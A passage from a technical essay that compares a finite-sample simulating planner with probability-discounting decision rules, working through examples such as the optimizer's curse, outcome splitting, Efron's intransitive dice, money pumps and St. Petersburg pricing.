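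Tail Discounting also can't reproduce the planner's randomness, or the excessive weight the planner gives to a prize it happens to draw. The planner turns down the four-prizes lottery in 39% of runs. In the standard example, it values the lottery at 0 in 98% of runs, as Tail Discounting does, but at 10,000/23 ≈ 435 units in nearly all the rest.

### When no single outcome matters much

Many options have payoffs spread smoothly over a range, with no single rare prize. For these options, the planner's average is nearly normally distributed around the true mean when n is large. If the payoffs are skewed, the distribution of the average is still slightly skewed too, so the median estimate is a little below or above the mean. This median determines the majority choice between the option and a certain payment.

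The size of this gap follows from a standard correction to the normal approximation, the first-order Edgeworth expansion. As given in *Explicit non-asymptotic bounds for the distance to the first-order Edgeworth expansion* (2021), it puts the probability of a result no higher than x at

Φ(x) + (v/6)(1 − x²)φ(x)

Here x is the distance from the true mean in standard errors, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal. The skewness v measures how lopsided the distribution is, and is positive if the long tail is on the high side. For an average of n draws, v = s/√n, where s is the skewness of a single draw.

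At the median, the expression equals 1/2. Close to x = 0, Φ(x) is about 1/2 + xφ(0) and x² is negligible, so xφ(0) + (v/6)φ(0) = 0 and x = −v/6 = −s/(6√n). One standard error is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single draw. The median estimate therefore falls short of the true mean by about

s × σ / (6n)

Suppose an option's utility follows an exponential distribution with mean 10, so that small payoffs are common and payoffs several times the mean are rare. Its skewness s is 2 and its standard deviation is 10. With 100 samples, the shortfall is 2 × 10 / 600 ≈ 0.033, which leaves a median estimate of about 9.97. An agent using Tail Discounting with the matching threshold of 0.0069 values the same option at about 9.72. Its shortfall is about eight times the planner's, so for smooth payoffs the planner is much closer to expected utility than to Tail Discounting. If the long tail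 consists of bad outcomes, s is negative and the planner typically overestimates the option.

*The Practical Scope of the Central Limit Theorem* (2021) examines data with a skewness of about 5. The normal approximation's error is largest at the centre, at almost 0.05 with 50 samples and more than 0.03 with 100. A planner choosing between a certain payment and an option of exactly equal value with payoffs like these would therefore take the certain payment in about 55% of runs with 50 samples and 53% with 100.

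The shortfall formula doesn't work for rare prizes. In the standard example with n = 100, it gives a shortfall of 16.6 and so a median estimate of −6.6, but the lottery can't lose anything and the true median is 0. Even with many samples, evenly spaced payoffs need a further correction. This correction is as large as the skewness correction and depends on where the possible averages fall relative to the mean. *Explicit error bounds for lattice Edgeworth expansions* (Buhler, Gamst and colleagues, 2017) gives exact bounds for it. With n = 10,000, the shortfall formula predicts a median estimate of about 9.83 for the standard lottery, but the average can only be a whole number and its median is exactly 10.

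### Sample budgets for the historical thresholds

A planner needs about 0.69/t samples for its majority choice to have the threshold t, provided the prize is large enough that a single appearance in the samples determines the choice.

| Proposed by | Threshold | Matching sample budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nicolaus Bernoulli | 1/32 | 22 |
| Buffon | 1/10,000 | about 6,900 |
| Daniel Bernoulli | 1/100,000 | about 69,000 |
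| Condorcet | 1/144,768 | about 100,000 |
| Monton | 2⁻⁵⁰ | about 8 × 10¹⁴ |

A planner drawing a million samples per second would reach Condorcet's threshold in a tenth of a second and Monton's in about 25 years. Kosonen also rounds Monton's threshold to 1 in 2 quadrillion, which would raise the number of samples needed to 1.4 × 10¹⁵.

According to Hey and colleagues, Buffon thought that a long enough run of observations without an exception gives "moral certainty", and that an effect which constantly fails to occur counts as refuted. The planner goes further by giving no weight to outcomes missing from its sample, however small the sample is.

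Kosonen describes an awkward consequence of a sharp threshold. If an agent's threshold is just below 1 in 2 quadrillion, a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of a large enough prize can outweigh any certain payoff, while a slightly smaller chance counts for nothing. Kosonen suggests that a vague threshold might ease the problem somewhat. The planner's threshold is blurred in a related way, because lowering a prize's probability by 1% lowers the share of runs in which it appears by at most 1%. In any single run, though, the prize either appears in the samples or is ignored entirely.

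### Long menus

When the total number of samples is fixed, adding options leaves fewer samples for each. If the planner divides 1,000 samples between two lotteries, each gets 500, and the threshold for each is about 0.14%. Dividing them among 100 lotteries leaves 10 for each and raises the threshold to about 6.7%. The planner then misses even a 1 in 20 chance in 60% of runs.

When a fixed number of samples is split among more options, the planner is more likely to miss any particular long shot but can be more likely to choose one, because it picks the option with the highest sample average. Suppose it can choose between a guaranteed unit and any of 100 separate lotteries, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying 500 units. It draws 10 samples from each lottery, so each lottery's prize is missing from its own sample in 99% of runs. But at least one prize appears among all 1,000 draws with probability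 1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63. A lottery with one prize in its sample has an average of 500/10 = 50, so the planner prefers it to the guaranteed unit, although its expected value is only 0.5. If there were only one such lottery and it received all 1,000 draws, the planner would need to see at least three prizes to choose it, which would happen in only 8% of runs.

If the prizes were 10,000, the planner would pick a long shot just as often, and would be right to do so. Having many long shots to choose from makes the planner take more risks, whether or not they are worth taking. Hills, Noguchi and Gibbert, in *Information Overload or Search-amplified Risk?*, describe a similar effect in people. With more gambles to choose from, participants drew more samples in total but fewer from each gamble. They were then more likely to come across a rare event, and it had more influence when they did.

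An agent that always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased, because a high estimate is more likely than a low one to contain an error in the option's favour. This effect is called the optimizer's curse, after *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). The paper's simplest example has three options that are all worth exactly 0, with independent, normally distributed estimates that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, and with ten options it is 1.54. Because the options are equally good, the curse in this example affects only what the agent expects to get.

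The proof, which Ben-Haim also gives, is short. The option with the highest estimate can't be worth more than the option that is truly best, and its estimate can't be lower than that option's. It follows that

estimate of chosen − value of chosen ≥ estimate of truly best − value of truly best

The right-hand side is 0 on average because the estimates are unbiased, so the left-hand side is 0 or more on average. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) breaks the error down further for options with equal means, by adding up how much each additional draw from every option is expected to raise the highest total.

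The optimizer's curse weakens as the options become easier to tell apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options with true values of −1, 0 and 1, they originally calculated an expected disappointment of 0.22. After a reader found an error in the results, *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raised the figure to 0.54. The agent picks the best of these options 73% of the time.

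Long shots make the disappointment much larger. With the menu of 100 lotteries, the option the planner picks has an estimate of about 32 on average and a true value of about 0.7. Smith and Winkler note that positively correlated estimates reduce the curse, and a planner can sometimes arrange this by testing all its options in the same simulated states of the world. Ten shared draws include a state where a lottery pays out in only 1% of runs if all 100 lotteries pay out in the same state, but in 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65% of runs if each pays out in a different state.

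Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the estimates sceptically and combine them with prior estimates of what such options are worth. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), they do this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did another paper a year later. Suppose the planner has a prior belief with the same weight as 1,000 earlier draws that produced one prize. If it then draws one prize in ten samples, it estimates the probability of a prize at 2/1,010 and values the lottery at 500 × 2/1,010 ≈ 0.99, so it keeps the certain unit. The same belief also stops the planner from neglecting good long shots. If the prize were 10,000 and ten samples produced no prize, the planner would value the lottery at 10,000 × 1/1,010 ≈ 9.9 and take it.

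Ben-Haim objects that the agent has to get these prior probabilities from somewhere. A planner that samples because it doesn't know how likely the prizes are may well get them wrong. If its prior belief were equivalent to having seen one prize in 100 draws, then after ten samples with no prize it would value a 500-unit lottery at 500 × 1/110 ≈ 4.5, and would turn down the certain payoff of one unit every time.

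## Does the choice change when outcomes are described more finely?

An agent using Naive Discounting ignored all the winnings in the four-prizes decision because they were divided into four small chances. It can make the same mistake when its options stay the same but are described in more detail. Martin Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022) gives the example of drilling into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 similar houses has asbestos in the walls, and half of those have blue asbestos and half brown. If the agent's threshold for ignoring a risk is 1 in 15,000, it has to consider the release of asbestos dust. But it may ignore the release of blue dust and the release of brown dust if they are described separately, because each has a chance of 1 in 20,000, although the two are equally harmful.

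If outcomes are described in enough detail, the probability of each one, even a harmless one, falls below any threshold. Kosonen calls this the Outcome Individuation Problem. Smith points out that one could distinguish millions of results of drilling by the exact quantity and composition of the dust. An agent that deletes them all has no probabilities left to rescale, so the option no longer has a value. Expected utility does not have this problem, because the parts of a split outcome add up to the same amount as the whole.

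### Merging outcomes of equal value

The obvious repair, already part of Kosonen's version of Naive Discounting, is to count outcomes as one if the agent is indifferent between them. Blue and brown dust then form a single outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000, which the agent has to consider.

This does not help when every level of utility is improbable. Lowering the agent's threshold until some outcome counts can also fail. In Kosonen's example, an ideally thin dart hits a board on which every point is worth a different amount. The probability of hitting any particular point is zero, so no positive threshold is low enough. Kosonen suggests that one might tolerate this because such cases are rare in practice, but outcomes that differ slightly in value are common. Kosonen also notes that an agent using State Discounting could ignore a high probability of preventing a catastrophe, because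 the catastrophe could happen in many improbable ways, each with a slightly different value.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests merging neighbouring payoffs before discounting. The result then depends on how widely the agent merges them. Take the option from the previous section whose utility is exponentially distributed with mean 10, and apply Naive Discounting with t = 0.01 to intervals of equal width:

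| Width of each interval | Payoffs ignored | Value of the option |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 and above | 9.7 |
| 1 | 23 and above | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | all | undefined |

If the agent instead widens each interval until none is below the threshold, it ignores nothing and is back to maximising expected utility.

*A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* presents a more general difficulty for agents who ignore very improbable outcomes. Some lotteries have only improbable outcomes, none of which an agent should ignore, so these agents need a way to tell such lotteries from those in which a tiny probability of enormous value would otherwise decide the choice. According to the paper, any way of doing this either lets those tiny probabilities decide again or leads to cyclic preferences.

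### Splitting a loss into a thousand variants

Suppose a gamble yields 2 units with probability 0.99 and loses 1,000 units with probability 0.01. Its expected utility is 1.98 − 10 = −8.02, so a certain 1 unit is better. Now divide the loss into 1,000 equally bad variants, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. An agent that uses Naive Discounting with t = 1/1,000 and treats the variants as separate outcomes counts the loss before the split, so it takes the certain unit. After the split, it ignores every variant, values the gamble at 2 and takes it.

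Merging outcomes of equal value makes the agent count the loss again, but only if the variants are exactly equally bad. If their losses are 1,000.001 units, 1,000.002 units and so on up to 1,001, the variants have 1,000 different utilities and the agent ignores them all again.

A planner with n samples meets at least one variant with probability 1 − 0.99^n, the same as before the split. With 693 samples, the budget that matches a threshold of 1/1,000, this probability is 99.9%. A single loss lowers the option's average to about (692 × 2 − 1,000) / 693 ≈ 0.55, so the planner takes the certain unit in every run that includes a loss. Any particular variant appears in only 0.7% of runs, but the planner's choice doesn't depend on which one it draws.

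The reason is that the planner averages utilities and ignores everything else about the outcomes. The chance of drawing a utility in a given range is the total probability of that range, however many labels the range contains. If the variants are equally bad, the split doesn't change the numbers being averaged. Tail Discounting and Stochastic Discounting pass the test for a similar reason, since they apply the threshold to cumulative probability. With t = 1/1,000, Tail Discounting removes only a tenth of the 1% chance of a loss.

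The planner responds to added detail when a simulator has replaced outcomes of unequal value with their average. Suppose an investment succeeds with probability 1/100, and the simulator assigns every success a utility of 1,000, when in fact one success in 100 has a utility of 100,000 and the others have none. The expected utility is 10 under either description. Smith proves that splitting an outcome leaves expected utility unchanged, provided the utility of the whole is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its parts.

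A planner with 100 samples, choosing between the investment and one guaranteed unit, takes the investment in 63% of runs if it samples from the coarse description. If it samples from the detailed one, it takes the investment in only 1% of runs, because the prize now has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Tail Discounting with the matching threshold of 0.0069 gives the same reversal, valuing the investment at 3.1 units under the coarse description and at 0 under the detailed one. The planner's choice therefore depends on how much the outcomes were averaged before sampling, but not on how they are labelled.

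### Planners that prune

A planner that implements Naive Discounting would fail the splitting test. Instead of sampling, such a planner could list scenarios or expand a tree of possible events, and drop every branch whose probability is below a cutoff.

Suppose such a planner has to decide whether to send a convoy over an old bridge. A safe crossing is worth 10 units, a collapse is worth −2,000, and staying put is worth 0. There is a 4% chance of a storm, and in a storm the bridge collapses half the time. The planner drops any final branch whose probability is below 0.015.

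| Tree | Branches | Value after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of storm | calm 0.96; storm, bridge holds 0.02; storm, bridge collapses 0.02 | −30.2 |
| Storms from north or south, equally likely | calm 0.96; four storm branches of 0.01 each | 10 |

With the first tree, the planner keeps every branch and values the crossing at 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 2,000 = −30.2, so the convoy stays. With the second tree, it drops all four storm branches, leaving only calm weather, and sends the convoy. Adding wind direction to the tree therefore reverses the decision, even though wind direction has no effect on the bridge.

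A finite-sample planner with 100 samples draws at least one collapse with probability 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87. One collapse is enough to make the average negative, so the planner keeps the convoy at home in about 87% of runs with either tree.

Merging the two collapse branches would solve the problem here. But a planner that prunes while it is still expanding the tree may drop a branch before reaching its outcome, and then it has no utilities to compare. A long tree can also lose all its branches. Ten tosses of a fair coin produce 1,024 equally likely branches, so a planner with a cutoff of 1/1,000 drops every one. One simple safeguard is to add up the probability of everything dropped. In the second bridge tree the total is 0.04, well above the cutoff of 0.015. The total shows that the planner has discarded too much, but not whether the discarded part was dangerous.

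The philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach has instead proposed a relative cutoff, under which the agent ignores an outcome only if it is improbable compared with the most probable one. This prevents the agent from ignoring everything, but the choice still depends on how finely the outcomes are described. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) gives an example with a safe outcome of probability 0.998, a bad one of 0.002 and a relative cutoff of 0.003. The bad outcome is about 0.002 times as probable as the safe one, so the agent ignores it. If the safe outcome is split into two outcomes of probability 0.499 each, the ratio rises to about 0.004 and the agent has to count the bad outcome.

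### Does ignoring always depend on the partition?

Barrington argues that anyone who ignores improbable states is "inescapably partition-sensitive", where a partition is a division of all the possibilities into separate states. His main example has two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who each want to test a missile and have an absolute duty not to kill civilians. Each missile malfunctions with probability 0.004, and the commanders may ignore any state with a probability below 0.003. If Boris's missile malfunctions, it hits a building with 100 people in it. Doris's hits one of two buildings, containing 99 and 101 people, with probability 0.002 each. Boris may not test his missile, but Doris may test hers because each of her possible disasters falls below the threshold.

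Barrington points out that these are two different situations, each with a suitable description, so insisting on one correct level of detail doesn't help. Merging outcomes of equal value doesn't help either if Doris cares about the difference between 99 and 101 deaths. And since a danger can have any number of versions, an agent could end up ignoring a danger no matter how probable it is.

A discounter might respond by lowering the threshold when the partition is finer. Barrington replies with a third commander, Morris, whose missile malfunctions with a probability just below 0.003. Morris is permitted to ignore the malfunction and test the missile. Now suppose that, if the missile works, Morris also receives one of 1,000 different prizes. Each successful outcome then has a probability of about 0.001, so at the old threshold Morris ignores every outcome. If the threshold is low enough to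 include the successes, it also includes the malfunction, and Morris is no longer permitted to test the missile, even though the prizes only make the test more attractive.

This argument works against rules that check each state separately, but not against the planner or a rule that cuts off a fixed share of the worst outcomes. With 100 samples, the planner draws Morris's malfunction in 26% of runs, with or without the prizes. For both Boris and Doris, it draws a malfunction in 33% of runs. This consistency is not very reassuring, because the planner misses the danger to civilians in two runs out of three.

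### Small risks that add up to a near-certain death

Dividing a danger among many decisions is a more serious problem for the planner than dividing it among many outcomes. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) begin *Against the De Minimis Principle* by observing that no single threshold suits every population. They mention a lifetime risk of death of 10⁻¹², which the philosopher Martin Peterson regards as negligible. If everyone in their imagined population of 10²⁰ people faced that risk, about 100 million would die.

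The threshold therefore has to depend on the context, which creates a dilemma. If each local group applies the de minimis rule to its own share of a risk, every group may ignore the risk even though someone in the whole population is almost certain to die. If the rule applies to the whole population, a regulator assessing a new chemical has to consider its long-run effects together with those of all the other chemicals that people are likely to introduce. Agents with limited information and computing power can't do this, yet sparing them a full calculation was one of the main reasons for having the rule.

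Suppose a chemical gives each of 10 million people a 1 in a million chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 10, and the probability of at least one is 1 − e⁻¹⁰, or about 99.995%. A planner that simulates the whole population will almost certainly see a death in its first sample. It doesn't have to estimate the total probability or add anything up, so in this respect it avoids the second half of the dilemma. But it still needs a simulator that covers the whole population and produces deaths at the right rate, and someone has to supply the knowledge to build that simulator.

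If the planner decides about one person at a time and draws 100 samples per decision, it sees a death in about 0.01% of decisions, so it approves the chemical for nearly everyone. Sampling does not prevent this half of the dilemma, because the planner never simulates the deaths together.

Even a simulation of the whole problem may not show the planner what its own action contributes. Kosonen describes a case in which many asteroids are approaching the Earth. Each is very unlikely to hit, but at least one of them is likely to, and each defence system can stop only one asteroid, at a small cost. Suppose there are 1,000 asteroids, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting. The probability of at least one hit is about 63.2%, and stopping one asteroid lowers it by only 0.04 percentage points. With 100 separate samples for each option, the random error in the comparison is about 7 percentage points,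 so the planner can tell that a hit is likely, but its choice is close to random. If it instead tests both options in the same 100 simulated worlds, the defence makes a difference in only about 4% of such comparisons. In the rest, the planner does nothing, to avoid the cost.

### Normality instead of probability

Smith proposes a different test for which outcomes an agent may ignore, based on how abnormal an outcome would be, meaning how much special explanation it would require. A fatal accident on a short drive to the shops would require one, such as failed brakes or a driver who lost consciousness. Drawing the one marked ticket in a large lottery would not, because some ticket has to be drawn. An agent may therefore ignore the possible accident, but may not ignore the marked ticket if drawing it means that an innocent person dies, however many tickets there are. Probabilities still determine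 the weights of the remaining outcomes.

This rule handles splitting better because the abnormalities of the parts don't add together. "Blue or brown asbestos" is as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two, so if the agent has to consider an outcome, it also has to consider at least one of the parts that the outcome is split into. A finer description can still change the value of an option by separating off an abnormal part, but Smith proves that for any decision there is a level of detail beyond which further splitting makes no difference.

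The same feature causes a problem that Smith leaves open. Twenty supports hold up a damaged roof, which falls if any one of them fails. If each failure would be abnormal, so would a collapse, and the agent may be allowed to ignore it. But if each support fails independently with probability 0.05, the roof falls with probability 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64. Smith replies that a probability threshold is no better here, since the collapse can also be divided into improbable versions. The finite-sample planner handles this case easily because nearly two thirds of its simulated roofs fall.

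In *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023), Lundgren and Stefánsson object to Smith's rule on the grounds that abnormal dangers can be common. If a cancer depended on an abnormal but widespread condition, the rule could let an agent ignore a high probability of death. They also point out that extreme concentrations of radon gas are both more abnormal and more dangerous than ordinary ones, so the rule could let an agent ignore the worst cases.

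These objections show how much Smith's rule differs from the planner's behaviour. The planner responds to how often something happens, whatever its explanation. A set of 100 samples usually includes a common but abnormal disease, but almost never includes the marked ticket in a death lottery with a million tickets.

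## Checking for cycles, dominated choices and other inconsistencies

The planner reacts to a danger the same way however the danger is labelled, but its choices between options may still be inconsistent. If it picks A over B and B over C in most runs, it should also pick A over C in most runs. Otherwise its majority choices don't form a ranking, and no rule that values each option independently of the others can match them.

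### Efron's dice

The statistician Bradley Efron invented four dice that make a good test, and Martin Gardner introduced them to the public in a 1970 magazine column, according to *Intransitive Dice* (2013). Their faces are:

- A: 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 (mean 2.67)
- B: 3 on every face (mean 3)
- C: 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 (mean 3.33)
- D: 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 (mean 3)

Suppose each die is an option and the number it shows is the utility. A planner with n = 1 and independent draws rolls each of two dice once and picks the one with the higher number. A beats B when A shows a 4, and B beats C when C shows a 2, so both have a probability of 2/3. The other two pairs take one more step:

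C over D: 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

D over A: 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3

The majority choices therefore form a cycle. Within a single run the planner is consistent, because the four dice give four different numbers, which can be ranked. The cycle appears only when we count choices over many runs. Majority voting can also produce a cycle even if every voter has a consistent ranking. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) lists both majority rule and a preference for the die that is more likely to win as sources of cyclic preferences.

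At n = 1 the planner thus follows the "most probable winner" rule and no form of discounting. Among the forms of discounting, only State Discounting can produce a cycle. But the rarest combination of results from any two of these dice has a probability of 1/9, so an agent with a threshold below that ignores nothing and chooses by expected utility.

When all four dice are available, the planner picks C and D in a third of runs each, A in 2/9 and B in 1/9, although B beats C two times out of three when they are the only options.

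With two draws, the possible totals are as follows.

| Die | Totals and their probabilities |
|---|---|
| A | 8 (4/9), 4 (4/9), 0 (1/9) |
| B | 6 (1) |
| C | 12 (1/9), 8 (4/9), 4 (4/9) |
| D | 10 (1/4), 6 (1/2), 2 (1/4) |

B now beats A unless A totals 8, which gives B a probability of 5/9. C beats B with a total of 12 or 8, also 5/9. For the other two pairs:

C over D: 1/9 × 1 + 4/9 × 3/4 + 4/9 × 1/4 = 5/9

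D over A: 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 5/9 + 1/4 × 1/9 = 5/9

B and D are equally likely to win. C beats A in 33/81 of runs, loses in 16/81, and ties in the rest. (James Grime's *Non-transitive Dice* gives A no chance against C here, but A wins when it totals 8 and C totals 4.) The cycle is gone, and the planner ranks C first, B and D tied, and A last, as expected utility does.

One more draw brings the cycle back in the opposite direction. Over three draws, C totals 6 plus 4 for every 6 it shows, and D totals 3 plus 4 for every 5. C therefore wins only if it shows at least as many 6s as D shows 5s:

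8/27 × 1/8 + 12/27 × 1/2 + 6/27 × 7/8 + 1/27 × 1 = 53/108 ≈ 0.49

| Pair | One draw | Two draws | Three draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, 67% | B, 56% | B, 70% |
| B and C | B, 67% | C, 56% | C, 70% |
| C and D | C, 67% | C, 56% | D, 51% |
| D and A | D, 67% | D, 56% | A, 51% |

With four draws the planner agrees with expected utility again. The results also depend on how it draws. If one number from 1 to 6 selects a face on every die, with the faces of each die in increasing order, the cycle still appears at one draw. The reverse cycle at three draws does not, because C now beats D, and D beats A, in 58% of runs each.

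### Rankings that change with the budget

Pairwise comparison can also give inconsistent results with dice other than Efron's. *Schütte's property for sets of tournaments and an application to dice games* (Jeffries, 2026) gives five three-sided dice with faces (10, 10, 10), (0, 0, 30), (7, 7, 19), (9, 9, 14) and (3, 3, 26). The first die is more likely than not to beat each of the others over one roll, the second over two rolls, and so on up to the fifth over five. The third die has the highest mean, 11, so a planner that compares these dice in pairs, using one to five rolls, favours the best die only when it uses three. Some of the winning probabilities are only around 0.51.

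When two dice are rolled enough times, the one with the higher mean becomes more likely to have the higher total. The likely winner may keep changing if their means are equal. Buhler, Graham and Hales (2018) prove in *Maximally Nontransitive Dice* that for any number of dice, there is a set of that size in which every possible pattern of pairwise wins occurs for infinitely many numbers of rolls. An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between dice with equal means, so the planner loses nothing by choosing any one of them, but it could lose by paying to switch from one die to the next.

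### Choosing an option that is worse in every state

Suppose a coin toss determines the payoffs of two options. One pays 11 on heads and 1 on tails. It dominates the other, which pays 10 on heads and 0 on tails.

A planner that draws once from each option independently picks the worse one if it simulates tails for the better option and heads for the worse, which happens in 1/2 × 1/2 = 25% of runs. A few more draws make this error more likely. With n draws from each option, the worse option has the higher average if its sample contains over n/10 more heads than the other's. Up to n = 9, one extra head is enough, and the chance of getting at least one rises with n.

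| Independent draws per option | Runs in which the worse option has the higher average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 9 | 41% |
| 10 | 25% (and a tie in 16%) |
| 100 | 7% |

With shared draws, the planner uses each simulated coin toss to calculate both options' payoffs, so the better option's average is exactly 1 unit higher in every run, whatever the sample budget. More generally, a dominated option does no better than the alternative in any state, so its average over a shared sample can't be higher, and a planner with shared draws never strictly prefers it.

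The planner can still end up indifferent. The two lotteries that led Naive Discounting to a dominated choice differ only if a random number between 1 and 100 comes out as 50. With 100 shared draws, there is a 0.99^100 ≈ 37% chance that 50 never comes up and the averages are equal. If the planner then flips a coin, it takes the dominated lottery in about 18% of all runs. It can avoid this by drawing until the averages differ, because the first difference always favours the dominating lottery.

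Sometimes no common state links the options, as when two lotteries each depend on their own coin. The planner can still use one random number to sample both if it first orders each lottery's outcomes from worst to best. This leaves each lottery's probabilities unchanged and ensures that the planner never prefers a lottery to one that is at least as likely to reach every level of utility. But the planner has to know each lottery's full distribution in advance, and a planner that samples usually doesn't.

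### Independence

The Independence axiom applies when one lottery gives X with probability p and a third option Z otherwise, and another gives Y with probability p and Z otherwise. An agent that prefers X to Y should also prefer the first lottery to the second, because Z is equally likely in both and shouldn't affect the comparison.

Kosonen shows that Tail Discounting violates this axiom with a choice between nothing for certain and a gamble with equal chances of winning $1 and losing $1,000,000. Any sensible agent prefers nothing. Now mix each option, at 2%, with a 98% chance of a sure $1:

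- The safe mixture pays $1 with probability 0.98 and otherwise nothing.
- The risky mixture pays $1 with probability 0.99 and loses $1,000,000 with probability 0.01.

With t = 0.01, Tail Discounting removes the loss's entire probability and assigns the risky mixture a value of 1. It assigns the safe mixture a value of (0.98 − 0.01) / 0.98 ≈ 0.99. The agent therefore prefers the risky mixture, however large the loss is.

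A planner with n = 20 rejects the original gamble in all but about one run in a million, because it accepts only if all 20 draws win. Its choice between the mixtures is much less clear. The risky mixture's sample contains no losses in 0.99^20 ≈ 81.8% of runs, and its average is then exactly 1. The safe mixture's sample contains no zeros in 0.98^20 ≈ 66.8% of runs, and its average is then also 1.

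With independent draws:

- risky mixture wins: 0.818 × (1 − 0.668) ≈ 27%
- tie: 0.818 × 0.668 ≈ 55%
- risky mixture loses: 1 − 0.818 ≈ 18%

With shared draws, the risky mixture wins only if the sample includes the 1% state in which it pays $1 and the safe mixture pays nothing, but not the 1% state with the loss:

- risky mixture wins: 0.818 − 0.668 ≈ 15%
- tie: 67%
- risky mixture loses: 18%

If a fair coin breaks ties, the planner picks the risky mixture in 54% of runs with independent draws and 48% with shared draws. Its majority choice violates Independence only when the draws are independent. Tail Discounting can't reproduce this difference, because it depends only on each lottery's own probabilities.

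Shared draws don't guarantee Independence in general. The 98% branch adds the same amount to both averages, so only draws from the other 2% affect the choice, and 20 draws contain 0.4 of these on average. Mixing therefore has an effect like reducing the number of samples. With n = 1,000, the planner takes the lottery in the standard example in 63% of runs. If each option has only a 2% chance of coming up and the planner otherwise gets nothing, the chance of the prize falls to 1 in 50,000. The planner then sees the prize in 2% of runs and chooses the other mixture in nearly all the rest, whether the draws are shared or independent.

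### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, argues that agents who discount small probabilities are open to one because they violate Independence. The agent in the example starts with the risky mixture and knows everything that will happen:

1. An exploiter offers to replace the risky mixture with an identical one that pays slightly less in every state.
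2. If the agent refuses and the 2% branch comes up, it may swap the gamble for a certain nothing.

The agent knows it would accept the swap, so if it refuses the first offer, it will end up with the safe mixture. Under Tail Discounting, the safe mixture is worth 0.99 and the risky mixture is worth 1, so the agent pays any fee below about one cent to accept the first offer. It could have kept the risky mixture for free by refusing both offers.

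One possible solution is resolute choice, which means adopting a plan and sticking to it. A resolute agent would refuse both offers. But Kosonen rejects this solution because the agent would have to keep an even chance of losing a million dollars when it could have a guaranteed outcome of $0. Even an agent that isn't resolute would lock in the gamble beforehand if it could. Kosonen concedes that a defender may call this objection circular, since preferring the risky mixture just means wanting to lock in the gamble.

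The other defenses Kosonen considers also fail. An agent that ignores its own future choices avoids this pump but can be exploited by a reversed version. A ban on plans that cost more than an otherwise identical one also stops this pump, but the exploiter can evade the ban by changing the probabilities slightly so that the plans are no longer identical. The pump is therefore a serious objection to Tail Discounting as a standard of rationality, though Kosonen notes that agents with unbounded utilities are open to other money pumps even if they discount nothing.

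The same money pump works on a planner that looks ahead and draws 20 samples, but only in some runs. With a one-cent fee, the planner no longer pays when the sample averages tie, so it pays in 27% of runs with independent draws and 15% with shared draws. It would pay a fee of nearly five cents just as often, because a single zero among 20 draws lowers the safe mixture's average by about five cents. The fee matters much less than the mixture it pays to keep, which has an expected value of about −$9,999.

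An exploiter can make up for the planner's randomness by repeating the offer. Gustafsson notes, in a related case, that an exploiter who gets the money only with some probability still risks nothing. Suppose a planner with n = 1 holds one of Efron's dice and judges each trade in isolation. For a fee of 0.1, a broker repeatedly offers to swap the planner's current die for the one that beats it. The fee is too small to change which die wins, so the planner accepts two offers out of three on average and pays about 67 units over 1,000 offers.

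An agent with fixed cyclic preferences can avoid the simplest version of this pump by looking ahead, because it sees that one trade would lead it to buy back what it started with. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) presents a pump that works even on agents that look ahead.

The broker can exploit a planner that draws new samples for every trade even without a cycle. With two draws, the planner switches from B to C in 5/9 of runs and from C back to B in 4/9. If the broker always offers whichever of the two dice the planner doesn't hold, the planner accepts about 494 of 1,000 offers and pays the broker 49 units in total. An agent that always preferred C would pay only once, to switch from B to C.

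Keeping the samples prevents the planner from trading in cycles. If it rolls each die once and remembers the results, it has a fixed ranking and can trade up at most three times. Stored samples can also restore Independence. The planner could sample only the million-dollar gamble and value the risky mixture at 0.02 × (the gamble's sample average) + 0.98 × 1. Its ranking of the two mixtures would then always match its ranking of the gamble against getting nothing. The planner must know the 2% probability and simulate the branches separately, which is impossible if its simulator can only run whole scenarios from the start.

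## Pricing the St. Petersburg game from a finite sample

Every option so far has had a finite expected utility against which to measure the planner's errors. The St. Petersburg game, which pays 2^k units if the first heads comes on toss k, has infinite expected utility. A finite-sample planner still gives it a finite price, because the average of n simulated plays is always finite. That price therefore comes entirely from the sampling procedure. The discounting rules also give finite prices, which makes the game a useful calibration test.

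The planner's majority price for a play is the median of its sample average. Its majority choice is to buy at any price below this median.

### Feller's law

The mathematician William Feller proved in 1945 that the total of n plays, divided by n log₂ n, tends to 1 in probability. This means that for large n, the average of n plays is very likely to be close to log₂ n in relative terms. The proof in Gut (2010), *Limit theorems for a generalized St Petersburg game*, works by ignoring payoffs above a cutoff slightly larger than n, namely n log₂ n. It comes down to three facts:

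1. The chance that one play pays more than x is between 1/x and 2/x. The chance that any of n plays exceeds the cutoff is therefore at most 2/log₂ n, which goes to zero.
2. Each possible payoff adds 1 unit to the expected value, so the mean of the truncated game is the number of payoffs up to the cutoff, or about log₂ n + log₂ log₂ n. The second term becomes negligible compared with the first.
3. The expected square of a truncated payoff is the sum of 2^k up to the cutoff, which is less than 2n log₂ n. The standard deviation of the average is therefore less than √(2 log₂ n), which grows more slowly than log₂ n.

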